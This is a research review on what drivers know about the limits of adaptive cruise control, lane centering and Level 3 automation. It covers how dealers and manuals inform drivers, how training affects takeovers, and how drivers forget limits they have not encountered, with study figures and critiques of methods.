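# Do drivers forget what automated driving systems cannot do? Fading knowledge after initial training and the case for repeated education in the car

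## What do drivers need to know about automation limits, and how are they told?

Driving automation systems do part of the driving, or all of it for a while. They use cameras, radar and software to steer the car, control its speed or do both. Carmakers first sold them as comfort features on expensive models, but many ordinary family cars now have them. Every system works in some conditions and fails or switches itself off in others. The driver has to handle what the system cannot, and so needs to know roughly where its limits are. Many drivers hear about these limits once, around the time they get the car, and some never do.

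### The levels of automation

The usual vocabulary comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard that defines six levels of automation, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). A driver may have to step in at Levels 1 to 3.

Adaptive cruise control (ACC) is the simplest case. The driver sets a speed and a following gap. The car holds that speed until its sensors detect a slower vehicle ahead, then slows down to keep the gap and returns to the set speed once the lane is clear. The driver still steers, so ACC on its own counts as Level 1.

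Level 2 adds lane centering, which steers continuously to hold the car in the middle of its lane. *Driving with Partial Driving Automation Systems* (Greatbatch, Young and colleagues, 2025) explains that carmakers typically intend the combination for highways, and that the driver remains responsible for spotting and responding to every hazard. At Level 3, the car does all the driving under set conditions, and the driver may look away but must take over when prompted. SAE International calls Levels 1 and 2 "driver support systems" and Level 3 and above "automated driving systems".

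| | ACC alone (Level 1) | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the car does | Controls speed and gap | Controls speed and gap, and steers | Does all the driving, under set conditions |
| What the driver does | Steers and watches the road | Watches the road at all times | May look away, but takes over when asked |
| Who has to notice a limit | The driver | The driver | The car, which then alerts the driver |

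Blind-spot warnings, automatic emergency braking and lane keeping assistance have no automation level, because they only warn the driver or step in briefly. Lane keeping assistance nudges a drifting car back into its lane, and owners easily confuse it with lane centering.

Level 2 automation is still fairly new to most drivers. Greatbatch and colleagues cite estimates from the Highway Loss Data Institute, an insurance research body, that about 5% of registered vehicles in the United States had it in 2023, but that carmakers offered it on more than half of that model year's new vehicle lines.

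### Why the same car copes on one stretch and not on the next

Engineers call the conditions for which they built a system its operational design domain. A system limit is a condition that the automation cannot handle reliably. For example, a Level 2 car can drive for an hour without trouble on a straight, dry highway at noon with fresh lane markings. The same car can wander when the sun is low or roadworks have left two sets of lane lines, because its camera and radar no longer provide the information that the software needs.

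Researchers for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American research charity, have used questionnaires to ask drivers about many of these limits. The first four below appear in the test in *Perceptions of and Experiences with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (Mason, Reyes and colleagues, 2026), and the fifth appears in an older survey in *Vehicle Owners' Experiences with and Reactions to Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (McDonald, Carney and McGehee, 2018).

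- In a sharp curve, ACC may lose the vehicle ahead, because the bend carries it out of the sensor's view. The lane then seems clear, and the car speeds up.
- ACC may fail to detect a vehicle that is moving much more slowly. Stationary ones are a particular problem for radar, which also picks up echoes from every sign and bridge.
- Where lanes merge or split, lane centering may swerve after the wrong line.
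- Glare from a low sun can blind the camera that looks for the lane lines.
- ACC does not work well in thick fog or heavy rain and snow, even though it relies on radar.

Drivers can see fog, but glare is harder to recognize as a problem because a driver who sees the lane lines clearly cannot tell that the camera no longer detects them.

The full list of limits for any one car is much longer, and it differs between makes. DeGuzman and Donmez (2021) consider it impractical to expect drivers to learn and remember all of it. They suggest that training should concentrate on the driver's role and the general point that the systems are fallible. This is sensible advice for Level 2 drivers, who are supposed to be watching the road anyway. It is less useful to someone deciding whether to switch the system off before driving into a foggy valley, who needs to know how well that system works in fog.

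### One takeover, from signal to stable control

Suppose a Level 3 car is doing 60 miles an hour on a highway while its driver reads her messages. Roadworks close the lane ahead, and the car cannot handle them. It issues a takeover request, which some papers call a "request to intervene": a chime, a flashing symbol behind the wheel, perhaps a vibration in the seat. After about a second she looks up. Her hands find the wheel and her foot the pedal. She could now move the car, but she does not yet know what is around it. She has to find the closed lane, check her mirrors and choose between braking and changing lanes. Three or four seconds after the chime she brakes, which switches the automation off, and then she steers into the next lane. She turns the wheel a little too far and corrects. Perhaps ten seconds pass before she holds speed and lane as steadily as a driver who had been at it all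 along. (The times are only illustrative. They vary a good deal with the traffic, the warning and what the driver was doing.)

Takeover performance is how soon and how well a driver takes back control from the automation. Researchers usually measure the time from the takeover request to the driver's first deliberate action. Simulator studies commonly count an action as deliberate once the steering wheel turns more than about two degrees or the brake pedal moves more than a tenth of its travel. To judge how well the driver took over, researchers record how hard she braked, how sharply she swerved, how far she strayed from her lane and whether she hit anything. Many also report the smallest time to collision, meaning the seconds left before impact if both vehicles had kept their speed. A driver can react quickly and still take over badly, for example by wrenching the wheel round after one second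 and hitting the barrier.

At Level 2, the car may not issue a takeover request. If ACC loses track of the car ahead in a bend, it can accelerate without sounding an alarm because it is following its normal rule for an empty lane. The driver has to notice the problem herself, so her knowledge of the system's limits matters more than at Level 3. If she expects trouble in bends, she will already have her foot near the brake. Mason and colleagues cite a 2021 simulator study by Gaspar and colleagues in which drivers who understood ACC better reacted faster in several situations where the system did not respond.

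### How researchers test what drivers believe

A driver's understanding of automation is called a mental model, which *I don't know if I use it* (Mohammad, Calvert and Hagenzieker, 2026) defines as an internal representation of what automation can and cannot do. Drivers act on their mental model even when it is wrong.

Researchers mostly test mental models with true/false statements. Mason and colleagues used 16 about ACC and 12 about lane centering. "Provides full braking power when a frontal crash is imminent" is false for ACC, which brakes only moderately. For lane centering, "Functionality may be affected by sun glare" is true, but "Only steers when the vehicle is close to or crossing a lane line" is false, because it describes lane keeping assistance. Respondents also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 3, so that the researchers could distinguish a guess from a mistaken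 belief held with confidence.

Buyers of new and used cars alike got about 65% of the ACC statements and 67% of the lane centering statements right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing alone. If a driver knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest at random, the expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/2, so a score of 65% gives *k* = 0.30. By this estimate, the average buyer knew the answers to about 30% of the ACC statements. The estimate is crude because people also hold firm false beliefs, which pull scores below what guessing would give.

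McDonald and colleagues found one of those beliefs using a multiple-choice question. Of 514 owners who said they had adaptive cruise control (ACC), 58% correctly answered that the car may accelerate if the vehicle ahead moves out of the detection zone. But 24% answered that ACC can brake successfully in any situation as long as it has detected a vehicle ahead, a belief that gives drivers little reason to be ready to brake themselves.

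Drivers' ratings of their own understanding are a poor substitute for such tests. In the survey by Mason and colleagues, 44% of new-car buyers and 38% of used-car buyers rated their current understanding of adaptive cruise control in the highest category, yet the two groups had the same test scores. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Effects of Training Content and Approach on Drivers' Understanding* (2025) confirms that instruction raises test scores, though what drivers learn this way may fade.

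### The manual, the dealer, and trial and error

Later reports often repeat that fewer than half of owners consult the manual. Greatbatch and colleagues, for example, describe these owners as early adopters of Level 2 technology. But the figure comes from McDonald and colleagues, who asked about each system separately and not about Level 2 as such. Among their ACC owners, 48% had used the manual, 34% had learned by trial and error, and 25% had sought no information. For blind-spot monitors, 39% had used the manual. The owners had 2016 and 2017 model-year cars and answered in the second half of 2017. Only about 13% of those invited took part, and their median age was 59, so the share of all drivers who use the manual could well be lower.

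The share of buyers who read about ACC in the manual has hardly changed since. In a survey of 3,466 American drivers by Mason and colleagues in August and September 2025, about half of the buyers whose ACC-equipped car came with a manual had read about the system in it.

Greatbatch and colleagues write that over 75% of participants in earlier research had some instruction at the dealership and that less than 17% called it formal. They attribute these figures to focus groups, whereas Mason and colleagues attribute them to a survey and add that the smaller figure is a share of those who had received training. So about one driver in eight had formal instruction, in a sample drawn from the employees of a single company. The rest of those with training got an informal overview from a salesperson. *Driver trust in and training for advanced driver assistance systems* (Reagan, Gawron and colleagues,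 2021), which later reports list under the name of Lubkowski, is the source of both figures and covers an online survey of 223 drivers and focus groups with only 18. In the older survey by McDonald and colleagues, 45% of ACC owners remembered being offered training, and nearly nine in ten of these accepted.

Buyers of cars with ACC were more likely to recall the seller explaining how to use it than explaining its limits. Among those who bought new, 34% recalled being told how to turn it on and off, but only 12% recalled hearing when it might not work as expected. For used cars the shares were 23% and 6%. The conversations were up to five years old, so some buyers will have forgotten a warning they did get, but for safety that is much the same as not getting one. Some salespeople also don't know the systems well. McDonald and colleagues describe a study in which Abraham and colleagues sent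 researchers posing as shoppers to 18 dealerships. Six salespeople explained the safety systems thoroughly, and two gave wrong information on a safety-critical point.

Drivers are left to learn by trial and error. About three quarters of the buyers in the 2025 survey had tried to learn about their ACC, most of them by driving with it, and they rated driving as what had taught them most. Participants in Greatbatch and colleagues' focus groups said the same. Drivers can learn the buttons well enough this way, but they learn about a limit only if they encounter it, and a commuter on a straight, dry road may not encounter one for months.

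Drivers also seldom seek out the information they lack. Mason and colleagues offered a link to a five-minute guide at the end of their questionnaire. Of the 3,582 people who saw the offer, 11% clicked and 4% looked at any of the information. Telling people their own test score beforehand seemed to discourage them, as 6% of that group clicked, compared with 14% of those who saw a neutral message. The offer came after a long survey, which probably reduced the response.

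### Used, rented and borrowed cars

Any scheme that relies on the handover of a new car misses most drivers' circumstances. Used cars make up about 70% of passenger vehicle sales in the United States, and people also rent cars and borrow them from relatives. Mason and colleagues compared the groups:

| | Bought new | Bought used | Borrowed | Rented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not sure whether the car had ACC | 8% | 12% | 16% | 23% |
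| Seller, owner or someone else mentioned ACC | 66% | 52% | 40% | 19% |
| Read about ACC in the manual, if the car had one | 51% | 48% | 28% | 20% |

(The last two rows cover only people who said that the car had ACC.)

Renters had heard the least about their car's automation, and they also drove the newest cars. Of those who knew that their rental had ACC, 78% used it, compared with 64% of borrowers, often on holiday and presumably on roads they did not know. More than 60% of used-car buyers bought from a dealership of some kind, where a briefing is at least possible. Used-car buyers also scored as well as new-car buyers on the test, though this may reflect poor briefings for new-car buyers as much as good knowledge among used-car buyers.

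Drivers who own no car are also less sure whether they use ACC. Mohammad and colleagues re-analyzed a survey of 838 drivers that Kim and colleagues published in 2024. Overall, 6.4% answered "I don't know if I use it" about ACC, compared with nearly 12% of those who owned no car, though this group was small.

### Owners who do not know what their car has

Owners can also be wrong about which systems their car has. *Do I have it?* (Mohammad, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a study from Delft University of Technology, surveyed 1,487 American owners of cars from model year 2021 or later. It included only models that came with both ACC and lane keeping assistance as standard, according to a *Consumer Reports* catalogue, so any owner who denied having one of the systems was almost certainly mistaken. In the survey, 17.1% of owners denied having ACC and 29.4% denied having lane keeping assistance, even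 though 77.5% of all respondents were very or fully confident of their answer about lane keeping assistance.

Owners of newer cars were more often right about lane keeping assistance, with the share rising from around 61% for 2021 models to over 90% for 2025 models. Owners who were both right and confident mostly said this was because they had used the system. Those who were wrong and unsure were unusually likely to say "I never tried it" or that they had no prior information. The survey does not establish whether not trying a system led to the mistaken belief or resulted from it, since owners who think their car lacks a system are unlikely to try it.

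Every car in the sample had both systems, so Mohammad and colleagues could detect owners who didn't know they had a system, but not owners who believed they had one that their car lacked. The second mistake is probably more dangerous. A driver who mistakes ordinary cruise control for ACC will close in on slower traffic, expecting the car to brake.

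## What does one-time instruction achieve?

Initial instruction is any one-time teaching before or at first use of the automation, such as a manual, a dealer's talk, a video or an hour in a simulator. In most studies, it raises drivers' scores on tests of what the system cannot do. Its effect on how they drive is smaller and less consistent. Most researchers tested drivers within an hour or two of teaching them, before they had much time to forget.

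### Drivers who know the limits react sooner

Forgetting a system's limits matters only if knowing them helps drivers. *The Impact of Driver's Mental Models of Advanced Vehicle Technologies on Safety* (AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, 2020) describes an experiment in which Gaspar and colleagues tested whether it does, using a driving simulator at the University of Iowa. They divided 78 experienced drivers into two groups of 39, based on their answers to a screening questionnaire. Both groups learned how to switch ACC on and adjust it, but only one also received detailed information about how ACC works and where it fails. On a test before the drive, the better-informed group answered 93% of the questions correctly and the other group 66%. Mason and colleagues found a similar figure, 65%, among car buyers, so although the two tests differed, the less-informed group probably knew about as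 much as ordinary owners do.

The drivers then used ACC in traffic and faced several awkward situations. In three of them, ACC did not respond to the obstacle at all: a work zone, a slow motorcycle, and a vehicle driving off-center in the lane. In most situations, one or two cars in the next lane also made it hard to swerve.

The two groups were equally likely to switch ACC off for the work zone and the off-center vehicle, but the better-informed drivers were more likely to do so for the motorcycle. The groups differed more clearly in timing. Among drivers who switched ACC off, the less-informed ones were slower in all three situations and came much closer to the obstacle. Collisions were rare, but more frequent in the less-informed group. The better-informed drivers also stepped in more often when ACC had already begun to slow the car for a slow vehicle ahead, which is cautious but not necessarily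 a mistake.

It is unclear how much of this came from the teaching, because Gaspar and colleagues did not assign drivers to the groups at random, and the better-informed group may have understood ACC better from the start. Across the sample, though, higher test scores went with faster reactions, so knowing the system's limits seems to help drivers react sooner, however they learned about them.

### Higher scores, same decisions

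Random assignment removes that doubt. *Effects of Training Content and Approach on Drivers' Understanding of and Performance* (Zhang, Kim and Brennan, 2025) reports two experiments that used it, with 60 drivers each. In the first, everyone watched a video about ACC, lane keeping assistance and a Level 2 system modeled on Hyundai's. It explained what each system does, how to switch it on and off, and where it fails. Twenty drivers received only this training. Another 20 saw a version that also covered over-trust, distraction and the need to keep watching the road. The remaining 20 received feedback on a knowledge test before watching the basic video. A computer marked their wrong answers and gave the right ones, and an experimenter explained the mistakes.

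Average test scores before and after the training were as follows.

| | ACC | Lane keeping assistance | Level 2 system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic video | 70% → 82% | 81% → 87% | 60% → 75% |
| Video with driver issues | 75% → 86% | 80% → 90% | 65% → 76% |
| Video and feedback | 62% → 91% | 80% → 92% | 64% → 80% |

Every rise was statistically significant except the one for lane keeping assistance after the basic video. Feedback produced by far the largest gain for ACC. But the tests before and after training used the same questions, so the feedback group had already seen the right answers, and part of its lead probably comes from remembering them.

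The drivers then practiced in a simulator before driving through a series of scenarios lasting up to two minutes each. They were to switch the system off when they thought it had reached a limit and otherwise leave it on. All three groups made the correct decision about 70% of the time, with no significant difference between them. When drivers correctly switched the system off, 87% of their responses came after the limit had begun, by about ten seconds on average.

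Drivers' decisions depended far more on the scenario than on the training. In heavy traffic, 98% of drivers responded correctly, and 92% did when the speed limit dropped. But only 48% switched off lane keeping assistance where the lane lines had faded, and 43% switched off ACC for a dark tunnel. Drivers also made the opposite mistake, with 42% switching off the Level 2 system on a moderate highway bend that it could handle. They seem to have reacted more to what looked dangerous than to the limits they had just learned.

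The test design may explain some of this. The researchers programmed the systems to keep working in every scenario, even those that represented the systems' limits, and a few drivers said afterwards that they had left a system on because nothing went wrong. Drivers get the same misleading evidence in real cars, where a system often works in conditions that its manual warns about. But a driver who watches the road and leaves ACC on in a tunnel while it is working well has not obviously done anything unsafe.

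The result is also narrower than it may appear. Every group had training, so the experiment compares kinds of training and cannot tell whether training is better than none. The groups also finished with similar knowledge. Their final ACC scores ranged from 82% to 91%, a much smaller gap than the 27 points between the groups in Iowa, which left little room for differences in driving. And the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Each group made 160 scored decisions, about 70% of them correct, so the margin of error on the difference between two groups is roughly

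1.96 × √(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 160) ≈ 0.10,

or 10 percentage points. The true margin is probably somewhat wider, because several decisions came from each driver.

The second experiment compared ways of teaching. Half the drivers learned from a video and half in a Hyundai on a test track. Within each half, some only watched, while others practiced by answering questions during the video or by driving three laps with the systems on. Average scores after training ranged from 81% to 96% and were higher for those taught in the car. Again, neither the place nor the style of teaching significantly affected how often drivers made the right decision.

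This time ACC really failed in one scenario. It did not keep its distance from the vehicle ahead, which could stop suddenly. Drivers crashed 28 times in 540 trials, including 12 crashes in a sharp bend with ACC on and 8 in heavy traffic. The study examined both situations as limits of ACC. In the bend, drivers apparently failed to anticipate the curve or expected ACC to slow down for it. In heavy traffic, some were unsure whether ACC would adjust to the slow vehicles, and others braked too late. These drivers had finished their training earlier in the same visit.

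In one comparison in the first experiment, drivers who had learned about driver issues held their lane more steadily than those who had received feedback, although the feedback group had gained the most knowledge. Training about the driver's responsibility may therefore change behavior without teaching drivers many facts.

### Knowing a limit and noticing it

A written question such as "Does the system work well in direct sunlight?" gives the driver the relevant condition. On the road, she has to notice the sunlight, connect it with what she learned, and decide to act while also driving. A driver who gets full marks on the test can still fail at any of these steps.

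Merriman, Revell and Plant (2023), in *Training for the safe activation of Automated Vehicles matters*, asked drivers to decide when it was safe to switch on an automated system, so the results apply only indirectly to takeovers. The system was more advanced, with some Level 4 capabilities, and could drive itself in good conditions on certain roads. Fifteen drivers had no training, 15 read a nine-page manual, and 15 completed a package of written information, 20 video clips with questions and feedback, and an acronym for the steps to follow. All 45 then drove on a simulated motorway and had two minutes to decide in each of five scenarios, two safe and three unsafe. The study recorded drivers' reasons as well as their decisions, which makes it easier to see where they went wrong.

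Both the manual and the package led to more correct decisions than no training, and they did not differ significantly from each other. The table shows how many of the 15 drivers in each group wrongly decided that it was safe to switch the automation on.

| | No training | Manual | Training package |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glare | 12 | 1 | 2 |
| Debris on the road | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Potholes and cracks | 11 | 8 | 10 |

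Instruction greatly improved decisions about glare. Untrained drivers reasoned that the car could see if they could, or that its sensors would see better than they did. One sentence in a manual is enough to correct that belief. Instruction made little difference for potholes. Ten drivers who had completed the package still got this scenario wrong, and none of them mentioned the road surface. They gave good reasons for switching the automation on, such as clear lane markings and dry weather. Without eye tracking, Merriman and colleagues could not tell whether these drivers had missed the potholes or thought them irrelevant. Most of those who misjudged the debris had seen it but thought the road would be clear after the first obstacle.

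Drivers who used the package did find the decisions less mentally demanding than those who read the manual, and they gave fuller reasons for them. But the package took about 45 minutes, while most manual readers finished in about 15, so the extra time may explain some of the difference.

Manuals have done less well when drivers had to decide whether to take over. In a 2019 study of Level 2 driving by Boelhouwer and colleagues, information based on owner's manuals did not help drivers make that decision. Ebnali, Lamb and Fathi (2020), in *Familiarization tours for first-time users of highly automated cars*, add that the information did not give drivers an adequate mental model either. They attribute the conflicting results in this field to differences in what researchers taught and how they tested it. One plausible difference is the time available. Merriman's drivers could take up to two minutes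 to answer a single yes-or-no question, which is much more like a written test than a takeover.

### What practice adds

Drivers can rehearse the rapid sequence of actions needed for a Level 3 takeover. In *Enhancing Novice Drivers' Takeover Behavior in Conditional Automated Driving*, Wang, Wang and colleagues tested whether this rehearsal has any benefit beyond that of an explanation. Their 48 participants were new drivers who were 22 years old on average and had never used driving automation.

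Sixteen drivers learned only the basics of using the system. Another 16 also discussed recent crashes, studied the limits of Level 3 automation and the effects of distraction, and learned about their responsibilities and legal liability. The remaining 16 received all of this instruction and then practiced takeovers. An instructor taught them to look up from the screen and scan the road and mirrors, switch off the automation, then watch the traffic and choose a maneuver. They rehearsed takeovers four times in the simulator and received feedback on their speed and accuracy after each attempt.

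In the test that followed, each driver had to take over four times, before a construction zone or a patch of dense fog, with 6 or 10 seconds' warning. Until then they did arithmetic or a memory task on a screen. Compared with drivers who knew only the basics, the group with the fuller explanation took over about 0.85 seconds sooner, and the group that had also practiced about 0.82 seconds sooner. So the explanation improved speed, and practice added nothing further. (The lesson combined facts about limits with a message about responsibility, and the experiment cannot separate the two.)

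Drivers who had practiced also looked at their mirrors and the roadside more often before the takeover request, and rated the takeovers as less demanding than either of the other groups did. They stayed about 11 centimeters closer to the center of the lane than drivers who knew only the basics. Wang and colleagues conclude that practice also improved lane position compared with the explanation alone, but their statistics do not support this. The practiced drivers completed fewer of the on-screen tasks, which is only partly a benefit at Level 3, where much of the appeal is the freedom to do something else.

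Ebnali and colleagues isolated the effect of practice better. They randomly assigned 84 people to no training, a video, or one of two virtual-reality tours, then tested them in a Level 3 simulator. Both tours used the same headset and material and included practice takeovers, but one group drove with a handheld game controller and the other with a steering wheel and pedals.

| | Knowledge test score | Time to take over at the first critical request |
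|---|---|---|
| No training | 32% | 4.6 seconds |
| Video | 46% | 3.7 seconds |
| Virtual reality with game controller | 63% | 2.9 seconds |
| Virtual reality with wheel and pedals | 66% | 2.8 seconds |

The two virtual-reality groups knew about the same amount and reacted about equally fast, but only the group that had practiced with a wheel and pedals kept a steadier position in the lane after the first critical takeover. The difference must come from the movements they had rehearsed, since both groups were given the same facts. The other groups caught up as they went through more takeovers. Of those who used the wheel and pedals, 38% reported moderate or severe dizziness during the tour, and 43% reported disorientation.

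Some practice has no such benefit. In the second experiment by Zhang, Kim and Brennan, drivers who had driven the Hyundai themselves took an average of 9.8 seconds to respond to ACC limits in the simulator, compared with 5.6 seconds for those who had only watched from inside the car. This was one significant result among many comparisons in small groups, so it may be a fluke. Driving three laps to try out the systems also differs from rehearsing a takeover four times with feedback on each attempt.

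A memorized routine falls between text and practice. The acronym in Merriman's package, RUDPA, stands for recognize, understand, decide, prepare and act. Merriman and colleagues also mention CHAT (check, assess, takeover), which Shaw and colleagues published in 2020 to help drivers remember how to take over. Such a routine applies whatever the reason for the takeover, so a driver who has forgotten the list of limits can still use it. Merriman and colleagues tested RUDPA only together with the videos, so their results don't show how much the acronym contributed.

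### How soon the tests came

Months may pass between a driver's briefing and the first limit she meets, but the experiments allowed much less time.

| | Automation | Drivers | When the driving test came | Knowledge test repeated on a later day? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaspar and colleagues | ACC | 78 | Same session | No |
| Zhang, Kim and Brennan | ACC, lane keeping assistance, Level 2 | 60 and 60 | Same visit | No |
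| Wang and colleagues | Level 3 | 48 | Immediately | No |
| Ebnali and colleagues | Level 3 | 84 | Same session, after an optional 30-minute break | No |
| Merriman and colleagues | Some Level 4 capabilities | 45 | Same session | No |

*Assessing the Effectiveness of Driver Training Interventions in Improving Safe Engagement* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) is an exception, because its 36 middle-aged and older drivers came back within a week. None had used ACC or lane keeping assistance before. At the first visit, three groups of 12 each had 30 minutes of training. One group read extracts from owner's manuals, and another read a summary with pictures on a tablet. The third used a simulator to drive through eight situations that showed the systems' limits, including a motorcycle that ACC may not detect and a bend too sharp for lane keeping assistance.

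All the drivers took the same quiz before the training, straight after it, and at the second visit. The gains below, in percentage points, are calculated from the coefficients of the researchers' statistical models.

| | True/false, straight after | True/false, second visit | Multiple choice, straight after | Multiple choice, second visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | +28 | +25 | +49 | +46 |
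| Summary | +18 | +21 | +67 | +60 |
| Simulator | +11 | +17 | +40 | +42 |

Overall, scores did not fall significantly between the first and second visits. The summary group gained the most on the multiple-choice questions, but it also lost the most on them afterwards, about 7 points. Immediately after training, the simulator group had gained significantly less than the manual group on the true/false questions. These results provide no evidence that simulator practice is a better way to teach drivers facts, though it may well teach them how to handle a situation.

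This is weak evidence that the knowledge lasts, even for a week. With only 12 drivers in each group, a moderate loss could easily have gone undetected. More importantly, the drivers took the final quiz straight after driving on the road for 30 to 40 minutes with ACC and lane keeping assistance, with an experimenter in the car who could answer their questions. The drive may have refreshed what they had forgotten or taught them something new. That would explain why some scores went up. Giving the quiz before the drive would have been a cleaner test.

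The road drive also provides little evidence about safety. Zhang, Guo and colleagues counted how often drivers switched the systems on and how long they left them running, but did not measure whether drivers took over at the right moments. Drivers who had read the summary activated lane keeping assistance 1.4 times as often as those who had read the manual, and ACC 1.45 times as often. The researchers interpret this as safer and better-informed use. But a driver can only switch a system on again after it has gone off, so a high count may reflect good judgment about when to stop using it, or trouble keeping it running.

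A less encouraging study by Noble and colleagues in 2019 compared manuals with multimedia training. Knowledge improved only a little, and behavior hardly at all.

A week is also short compared with the six months or more of ownership in which a driver might forget what she learned, or learn the system's limits from the car itself. Wang and colleagues suggest bringing trained drivers back to the simulator after weeks or months, or recording their takeovers in everyday driving.

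## Does knowledge of the limits fade once drivers use the system?

Drivers tend to remember the limits they encounter on the road and forget those they have only read about. The evidence comes from two small German experiments, one of which followed drivers for six weeks and the other for two months. In an American study, new car owners' average knowledge of the limits rose slightly over six months. This does not necessarily contradict the German results, because the owners had not all received the same initial briefing, and average knowledge can rise even as drivers forget particular limits.

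### Three descriptions of one system

Matthias Beggiato of Chemnitz University of Technology reports both German experiments in his dissertation, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*. He studied people who were new to ACC. He and Josef Krems first published the simulator experiment in 2013.

They chose 51 drivers from 396 applicants and formed three matched groups of 17. Each group received a different description of the same ACC. The correct description covered the problems that drivers would run into, the idealized one left those problems out, and the over-critical one added problems that never occurred. Everyone then used the ACC on the same 56-kilometer stretch of simulated highway three times within six weeks.

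Beggiato used a questionnaire to track the drivers' beliefs. As the drivers gained experience, the groups' beliefs converged on those of the correctly informed drivers.

| | Correct description | Idealized description | Over-critical description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems that drivers read about | The real ones | None | Extra ones that never occurred |
| How beliefs changed | The other groups moved toward this one | Drivers learned of the missing problems by meeting them | The extra problems tended to drop out |
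| Trust and acceptance | Rose steadily | Fell steadily, without recovery | Rose steadily from a lower start |

The correctly informed drivers experienced the same ACC failures as those given the idealized description, yet their trust grew. Beggiato concludes that failures do not damage trust if drivers know about them beforehand, and that carmakers gain nothing in the long run by hiding problems. Even the over-critical description lowered trust only at first.

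The problems that faded were not real, so drivers who stopped believing in them were correcting a mistake. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence of harmful forgetting than it may seem. But drivers cannot easily tell a false warning from a true one that has not mattered yet. If a manual warns that ACC may fail in heavy rain, and ACC works in the first three downpours, the driver's experience so far is the same as if the warning were false.

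### Less alert by the second drive

Questionnaires measure what drivers believe when asked. Beggiato also wanted to know whether they had the limits in mind while driving, so he had them work continuously on the Surrogate Reference Task, a standard side task in which a person picks out the odd circle in a field of similar ones. The task requires visual attention, so a driver who expects trouble ahead will look at the road and complete fewer rounds. Her completion rate is therefore a continuous measure of how wary she is, and it doesn't require her to stop and answer questions.

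Correctly informed drivers worked more slowly on the side task when a situation arose that the ACC might not handle. Drivers given the idealized description did so only after they had experienced the problem once, and then in similar situations on later drives. When drivers expected a problem that did not occur, their awareness had already dropped by the second drive.

A single uneventful trip of 56 kilometers, perhaps half an hour at highway speed, was enough to make drivers less watchful. This matters more than a lower questionnaire score because it concerns where they were looking. It also suggests that a warning can stop affecting drivers' behavior long before they would normally forget what it said.

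The result is harder to interpret because every drive used the same track, so drivers could learn where ACC had trouble as well as what kind of situation caused it. Someone who relaxes at a bend because nothing happened there last time may still be careful at an unfamiliar one. An experiment with a new road for each drive would separate these two kinds of learning.

### Ten drives on one route

Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues (2015), in *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*, followed 15 drivers who had never used ACC. The drivers first read about it in the owner's manual, then drove a car with ACC along the same route on real roads ten times within two months.

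Learning, trust and acceptance all followed the power law of learning, a common pattern in which practice brings large gains at first and ever smaller ones later. In its simplest form, the time or the number of errors that a task still costs after *N* sessions is

T(N) = T(1) × N^(−b),

where *b* depends on how fast people learn. Each doubling of practice reduces *T* by the same proportion. If *b* is 0.3, to take an illustrative value, a task that costs 100 units on the first drive costs 81 on the second, 62 on the fifth and 50 on the tenth. The first five drives achieve far more than the next five.

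In the experiment, learning, trust and acceptance leveled off after the fifth drive, which corresponds to 185 kilometers or 3.5 hours at the wheel, and did not decline afterwards. But drivers still tended to forget the limits of ACC that they had read about and not experienced.

The objection about false warnings does not apply here, because the drivers had read a real manual for a real car. The fixed route also makes the experiment reasonably similar to commuting, in which a driver repeatedly encounters the same few limits.

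Fifteen drivers are too few for a reliable estimate of how much people forget or how quickly. The experiment also had no comparison group that read the manual but did not drive, so it cannot separate the effect of using ACC from the effect of time passing. Repeated questionnaires may have hidden some of the loss, because being asked about a limit reminds drivers that it might exist. By definition, none of the drivers encountered the limits that faded from memory, so neither experiment could measure how well a driver copes when a forgotten limit comes up.

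Beggiato recommends that cars periodically remind drivers of system limits. The multifunction display found in most modern cars could show the reminders, or a built-in tutoring program could choose them. Such a program could also point out systems the driver has overlooked, which would help owners who do not know what their car has. He adds that most of the support should come during the first drives, when people learn fastest. The two recommendations are compatible if the early help covers how to use the system and the later reminders cover limits the driver has not encountered. Beggiato bases his case for reminders on the forgetting he observed, but he did not test any, so he had no evidence that they would reverse it.

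### Six months with a new car

Carney, Gaspar and colleagues (2022), in *An Examination of How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences*, followed drivers as they learned to use ACC in their own cars. They recruited 39 experienced drivers who had bought their first car with ACC, new or used, within the previous six weeks. They excluded two who repeatedly failed to report their mileage, leaving 37.

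The owners took the same test six times in about six months. It had 20 true/false statements and three traffic scenes in which they had to explain what ACC might do. In one scene, the car might lose track of the vehicle ahead in a curve. Of the 23 questions, eight covered how ACC works and 15 covered its limits. Owners also rated their confidence in their true/false answers.

| Week | How ACC works | Limits | Confidence |
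|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.5% | 57.5% | 70.6% |
| 2 | 88.5% | 60.0% | 72.6% |
| 4 | 90.2% | 64.5% | 79.4% |
| 8 | 87.5% | 65.6% | 80.2% |
| 16 | 86.8% | 64.3% | 82.5% |
| 24 | 87.8% | 65.9% | 84.1% |

The owners knew how ACC works from the start, but their score on its limits rose by 8.4 percentage points, 7 of them in the first four weeks. This pattern roughly matches Beggiato's learning curve.

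The rise is uncertain (*p* = 0.07). The published test statistic implies a margin of error of about 9.5 points, so the true change could be anything from a fall of 1 point to a rise of 18. The owners varied so much that the study would have needed about 90 of them for an 80% chance of detecting a rise of this size.

Even if the rise is real, the owners ended with large gaps. Random guessing would earn about 40% on the limit questions, assuming that nobody guesses the traffic scenes correctly. With the same correction for guessing as for the survey of car buyers, the average owner went from knowing about 29% of the answers to knowing about 43%. (Some wrong answers may have been right for the owner's own car, because the test described a typical ACC and actual systems vary considerably.)

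These figures cannot show how much instruction the owners forgot, because Carney and colleagues gave them no common briefing at the start. Each owner knew only what she had learned from a salesperson, a manual or the car itself. Some had also owned the car for weeks before the first test. If an owner heard about a limit at the dealership and forgot it before that test, the result would show only that she did not know it.

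### More confidence than knowledge

Confidence rose by 13.5 percentage points over the six months, a highly significant change. The percentages come from a four-point scale on which the lowest rating counts as 25%, so an owner with 84% confidence was not predicting that she would get 84% of the answers right. On the original scale, the average rose from 2.8 to 3.4, where 3 means "moderate confidence" and 4 means "high confidence".

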